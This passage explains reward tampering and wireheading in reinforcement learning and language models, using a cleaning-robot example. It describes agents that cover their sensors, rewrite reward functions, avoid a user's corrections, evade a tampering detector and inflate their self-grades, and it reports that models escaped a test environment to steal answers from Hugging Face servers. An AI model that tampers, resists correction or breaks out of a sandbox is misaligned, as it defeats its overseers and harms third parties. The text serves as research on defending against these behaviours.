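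The experiments also don't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Asking the model doesn't help much. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that reasoned so much about what its questioners wanted it to think that its answers fit nearly any interpretation.

### What a perfect internal reward would leave

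If the cleaning robot's reward always equaled the external objective, the robot could no longer gain by sweeping crumbs under the refrigerator. It could still learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did even though its reward was correct.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot continues to learn. Suppose it has learned to go to the kitchen every evening, which it values at 20. The family then starts eating in the hallway, which is now worth 12. Each fruitless trip lowers the kitchen estimate by a tenth, so it falls to 11.8 after five evenings. A robot with an accurate estimate for the hallway would then switch, while one that stopped learning at the factory would keep going to the kitchen.

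Even continued learning can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as driving down the stairs. It also can't correct the robot's estimate of the reward in places it avoids. If the robot once got stuck under the sofa and never returned, it would never receive the reward for the dirt there, even if that reward were perfect.

Language models trained with RLHF usually stop learning when developers release them, so a wrong goal lasts at least until the next round of training. A perfect reward model wouldn't remove reward-seeking, because a model that pursues approval would earn the same scores as one that pursues the user's interests. Højmark and colleagues point out in a summary of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that the approval-seeking model could still go wrong where nobody is grading it or where the grader no longer has power over it.

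A robot that computes its own reward has an advantage here, since it can evaluate its work wherever it goes. If it has learned to pursue the reward, it will clean unobserved rooms as well as observed ones, as long as cleaning is the best way to increase the reward. Cleaning may not be the best way if the robot can interfere with its own camera or scale.

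## When an agent alters what its reward function sees

The cleaning robot's camera reward is accurate only while a clean-looking image comes from a clean floor. If the robot can change the image without touching the floor, it can raise its reward without removing any dirt. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. In their model, the robot's observation is

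oₜ = O(sₜ; θₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the house, and θₜ describes how the facts that matter for the task show up in the observation. Some variation in θₜ is normal, for example when the images get darker in the evening. An agent tampers with the input if its actions push θₜ beyond the range the designer intended.

### Tampering, rewriting and gaming

Suppose three robots each earn 20 points in a dirty kitchen. The first tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, which is input tampering. The second rewrites its reward program to output 20 whatever the image shows, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. Their term also covers interference with the feedback that trains a reward function. The third collects carpet fluff, which its dust sensor has always counted as dirt. It has altered neither the sensor nor the program, so it is only gaming a badly chosen reward.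 Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one kind of gaming, but most gaming involves no tampering. The robot arm that opened the wrong drawer, for instance, did not interfere with its cameras, and the video accurately showed which drawer had moved.

Some cases are harder to sort:

- A robot that turns its head changes what its reward function receives, but it doesn't tamper, because the designer expected the camera to move.
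- A robot that closes its eyes may or may not be tampering. If the designer meant the lens cover to close during charging, closing it at the dock is normal use. Closing it in the middle of a dirty kitchen cuts the link between crumbs and image in a way she did not intend.
- A robot that tapes a picture over its lens is tampering, although the camera still records whatever is in front of it. This is why the definition refers to the facts that matter for the task and not to the whole state of the world.
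- A car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues count this as input tampering. If the receiver had failed by itself, the reward would be just as wrong, but the car would not have caused the failure.

The definition depends on what the designer intended, so it can classify acts with the same effect differently. A robot rewarded for not seeing dirt earns as much by facing the wall as by closing its eyes, but only closing its eyes might count as tampering. Sweeping crumbs under the refrigerator is a borderline case. It is gaming if the designer meant the camera to measure dirt on the visible floor, and arguably tampering if she meant it to measure dirt in the house.

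### Why a capable agent would have a reason to tamper

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's actions can affect the inputs to its reward function.
2. Some way of affecting them earns more reward than doing the task.
3. The agent can find this out.
4. The agent chooses actions for the reward they bring.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) argues that any agent in the real world will probably have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including the information that reaches it. This is easy to accept for a robot, since an arm that can wipe a lens can also cover it. The paper represents this control with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The box initially passes observations on unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program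 for the box, which can replace the observation with anything the agent likes.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple form of the second premise. "Wireheading" usually means tampering with one's own reward, and is named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1. Tampering always earns 1, working on the task earns at most some lower amount r on average, and the agent can tamper in every state. The best policy is then to tamper at every step. Each step spent on the task loses at least 1 − r on average, and the agent can't make up the loss later because tampering already earns the maximum at every later step.

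The requirement that tampering always be available is strong, because a robot may first have to fetch a photograph and some tape. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 per step, while tampering takes k steps of unrewarded preparation and then earns 1 per step indefinitely. Tampering has the higher return if γᵏ is above 0.8. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the preparation can take at most two steps for tampering to be worthwhile. With γ at 0.99, it can take up to 22, so a more far-sighted robot will accept a longer preparation.

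For the third premise, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that it has a delusion box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent expects a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

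P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will tamper by the time P reaches two thirds. One that expects 0.9 may not tamper until P reaches about 91%. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be this confident, and their ideal agent could not run on any computer. A real robot has to discover tampering by chance or work it out, and if it never touches its lens, it may never learn how much reward that would bring.

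Turner disputes the fourth premise, since a robot that has learned to pursue dirt has no use for a photograph. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, defend a version of it for an idealized agent that infers its goal from what it observes. If people send this agent a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent receives fits both explanations equally well. The agent then has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent. The argument applies to an agent that reasons about what its reward means, but much less clearly to a policy that maps images to wheel speeds.

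Everitt and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than the four premises suggest. They diagram what can influence what, and look for a path from the agent's action through the altered input to its reward. The agent has no reason to tamper with the input if there is no such path. If there is one, the agent may have a reason, but the diagram alone can't show that it does.

### What a robot loses by blinding itself

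A robot that computes its own reward has some protection against tampering that an agent scored by a separate system lacks. The cleaning robot uses the same camera for steering and for computing its reward, so if it put a photograph over the lens, it couldn't find the next room or its dock. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is weaker when the agent and its reward function share observations than when the reward function has its own. A robot with a separate camera for its reward could cover that camera and still find its way around.

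Ring and Orseau describe both arrangements. Their reinforcement learner receives its reward as a separate number alongside its other observations. It can program the delusion box to change that number to 1 and pass on everything else unchanged, so it stays fully informed. Another of their agents has a goal defined by its observations, so it must replace the observations themselves and loses the information they carried. They argue that it would use the box anyway, because it can reach its goal only once and has no further use for information afterwards.

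Blindness deters the cleaning robot from covering its lens only if the robot would lose enough later reward. Suppose covering the lens earns 1 per step and cleaning earns 0.5, but a blind robot can't find its dock and stops for good when its battery runs out after T steps. Covering the lens has the higher return if γᵀ is below 0.5. If the battery lasts 500 steps, a robot with γ at 0.99 will cover its lens, while one with γ at 0.999 will keep cleaning. Far-sightedness discourages tampering here, although it made the robot more willing to prepare for tampering earlier.

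The robot could also drive to its dock first and cover the lens there. It would then have power and reward for as long as nobody intervened. Ring and Orseau similarly expect that a goal-seeking agent that can be destroyed might look for a safe place, or remove threats, before using the delusion box.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds. Its task is to push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest observation of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

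The shared view doesn't protect the reward here because the agent hardly needs to see. The grid is small and the goal area doesn't move, so an agent that has learned the route can follow it without seeing.

Suppose we change the grid so that the goal area covers four tiles and keeps moving, and the agent has to find it by looking. With a clear view, the agent spends all its time there, and each picture reduces that time by a quarter of the total. The one real diamond moves with the goal area, and the agent can see it until the fourth picture covers it.

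| Fake diamonds | Time at the goal area | Diamonds in view there | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 0 |

The agent no longer blinds itself completely, but it still does best with one or two pictures. If a single picture reduced its time at the goal area by more than half, it would do best with none. Sharing a sensor therefore deters tampering only where the agent loses more than it gains from even slight tampering. For example, a cleaning robot could stick a small picture over the part of the lens that shows the floor nearest to it and use the rest of the lens to steer.

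### Rewards from the record and from beliefs

One remedy is to base the reward on the robot's whole history of observations and actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there must be a history-based reward that avoids input tampering, because the reward can stop as soon as the history departs from that policy. In the grid, the agent would get this reward only for moving up one step, then moving right, and then stopping. This reward is nearly useless as a design because anyone who could write it could program the policy directly. A more practical version would let the robot clean in its own way but withhold the reward if its arm moved toward the lens just before the floor began to look spotless. The designer would have to anticipate such tricks.

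A belief-based reward could cover tricks the designer hasn't thought of. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute its reward from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them. If the cleaning robot taped a photograph over its lens, a good model would account for the tape and predict that the crumbs were still on the floor. The expected grams of dirt would stay the same, so the robot would earn nothing.

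Hibbard analyzes a toy world with three hidden on-off variables. They follow a fixed cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of deviating at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite both observations with any values, but this makes its guesses worse, because each step without seeing the real values adds another chance that it has lost track of the cycle, and a guess without information is right only half the time. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

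In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep looking, though fake observations wouldn't raise its reward either. A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to describe the objective before the agent has learned its model. Her description of "dirt" may then match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that a bad model leads to much simpler disasters than tampering. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

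Everitt and colleagues add that retraining a model can change what its belief states mean. One version might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would reward the robot for dirty floors under the second. The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. The observations also have to show, at least sometimes, whether the task is done. Their grid meets this second condition because the agent's view is clear at the start and a fifth picture removes all the others. A model trained to predict future observations therefore needs to keep track of the real diamonds.

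### Judging plans by today's reward function

Current-reward optimization addresses a different problem, in which an agent rewrites its reward function. The agent evaluates every plan with the function it has now. A plan to make the program output 20 forever scores nothing, because the present function gives no reward for a dirty house. This does not stop input tampering. If the present function scores images, it will give a high score to the predicted image of a taped photograph. A designer who wants protection against both problems must combine current-reward optimization with a reward based on history or beliefs.

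It also matters how the agent plans for its own future. In another version of the grid, the reward function starts out wrong and pays for rocks. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. Everitt and colleagues work out what three kinds of agent would do:

- An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
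- An agent that uses its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function, but plans as if that function would always guide it, doesn't avoid the user. It gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

The third design seems best for a household robot, since its owner will want to correct it. The second would protect the reward function from accidents, but also from her corrections. Even the third can give the robot a reason to interfere unless the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions. For example, an agent might change its reward function to persuade someone that it will cooperate.

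### Feedback on an action the robot did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent can corrupt any feedback it receives. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and only that score changes the policy. The score, called approval, already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent learns from one step at a time, with the discount factor γ set to 0.

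Suppose the robot can clean, which the supervisor scores at 1, or cover its lens, which she scores at 0. Covering the lens also adds 10 to whatever score the robot records next. If it does each half the time, the average recorded scores are:

| Method | Cleaning | Covering the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Score for a separate query | 6 | 5 |
| Separate query, but the bonus reaches only queries about covering | 1 | 5 |

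With separate queries, the bonus raises both averages by 5, so cleaning stays ahead by 1, as it would with a bonus of any size. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average change to the policy is the same as without corruption if the corruption adds the same amount to every query. The last row shows what happens when it doesn't. They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can tolerate some violations if the agent rarely takes the actions that cause them. In the example, cleaning would come out ahead if the robot covered its lens less than 10% of the time.

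They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The table shows results after training:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
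| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary learner almost stopped collecting apples. The remaining 6% tampering rate under decoupled approval is probably accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks disturbed them equally often. The detector ended 98% of episodes when used on an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

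Approval alone removed most of the tampering because a short-sighted agent won't make a detour to reach the blocks, though it still moved them when they were close to its path. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied short-sighted training in a simpler world, where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to push one box in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. When the agent optimized only one step ahead and an overseer's approval supplied the foresight, it pushed in a single box as intended. A reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found tampering in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none with short-sighted training and ideal approval.

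This safeguard fails against a lens cover that closes in one step, because the reward is immediate. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent single-step tricks. Approval must also reflect how good an action looks beforehand. When they based approval on what happened after the action, the agent again learned to exploit it.

All these results depended on a good source of approval. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, approval came from a network trained on the true reward. A robot alone in a house would have to ask its owner to judge actions it had not taken, which she may find hard, or rely on a model of her judgments. Either way, its reward would no longer come only from its own sensors.

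### When the input is a person's judgment

In RLHF, the input an agent might corrupt is a person's judgment or the record of it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. It could learn to change his wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy, or to make him more inclined to give high ratings. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and group it with reward function tampering, because the judgments determine what the reward model will reward. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object interfered at an earlier point, by changing what the raters could see.

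A chatbot in a single round of RLHF has little opportunity to do this, because the reward model is frozen, people have already made their judgments, and the reward model takes the answer itself as input. The opportunity grows when developers retrain the reward model on ratings from users who have talked with the chatbot for months, or when an agent can access the computer that stores the ratings.

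RLHF lacks the protection that shared sensors provide. A chatbot doesn't use its raters' eyes or memory to do its work, so it loses nothing when they are misled. It resembles the robot with a separate reward camera.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies for feedback tampering. An agent could treat people's judgments as evidence about a fixed objective. It would then gain nothing by misleading a rater, because a misled rater's judgment is poor evidence. However, the designer would have to specify how judgments arise, including those the agent has influenced, and an agent seeking evidence might press people too hard for answers. Alternatively, the agent could optimize the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy. The household robot, for example, might use the marks its owner would have given if it had only shown her each room and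 waited. To estimate those marks, it would need a good model of how she gives them.

### What models and robots have done

Language models readily inflate their own scores when training rewards them for it. Africa and Ting trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, one model's grades for its news summaries rose nearly to the maximum, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score. The models overrated their summaries by 0.92 on average when their grades determined the reward, and by 0.55 when their grades had no effect on it. So much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the reward added the rest. Inflating the grade is an extreme case of input tampering, because the model writes down its own reward.

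Farquhar and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini write tests for a programming problem, then write a program that earned reward for passing them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With short-sighted training, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had instructed the model to start out as a bad programmer, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this behavior from reward, but not how often an ordinary model would.

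Models have also interfered with tests outside small experiments like these. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the solution to a problem they had been given. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, stealing an answer is closer to gaming than to input tampering, because the check on the answer still works as designed.

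Nobody appears to have reported a physical robot that learned to tamper with the inputs to its own reward. The known cases on real hardware are gaming, where the robot exploits a flaw in the reward function itself. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a marked path learned to zigzag backward so it could repeat the first straight stretch. Its sensors worked normally. People do tamper with their own inputs, and Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as an example.

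The lack of robot cases may mostly reflect how little robots practice. Uesato and colleagues' ordinary learner trained for 24 hours, or roughly 300 million simulated steps. A real robot making ten decisions per second would take 720,000 steps in 20 hours. Many robots also learn from cameras they can't reach, supervised by a person who would stop any tampering. A household robot could get far more practice in a simulator before delivery. If the simulated robot could cover its lens, it might learn to do so there and keep doing it in the house.
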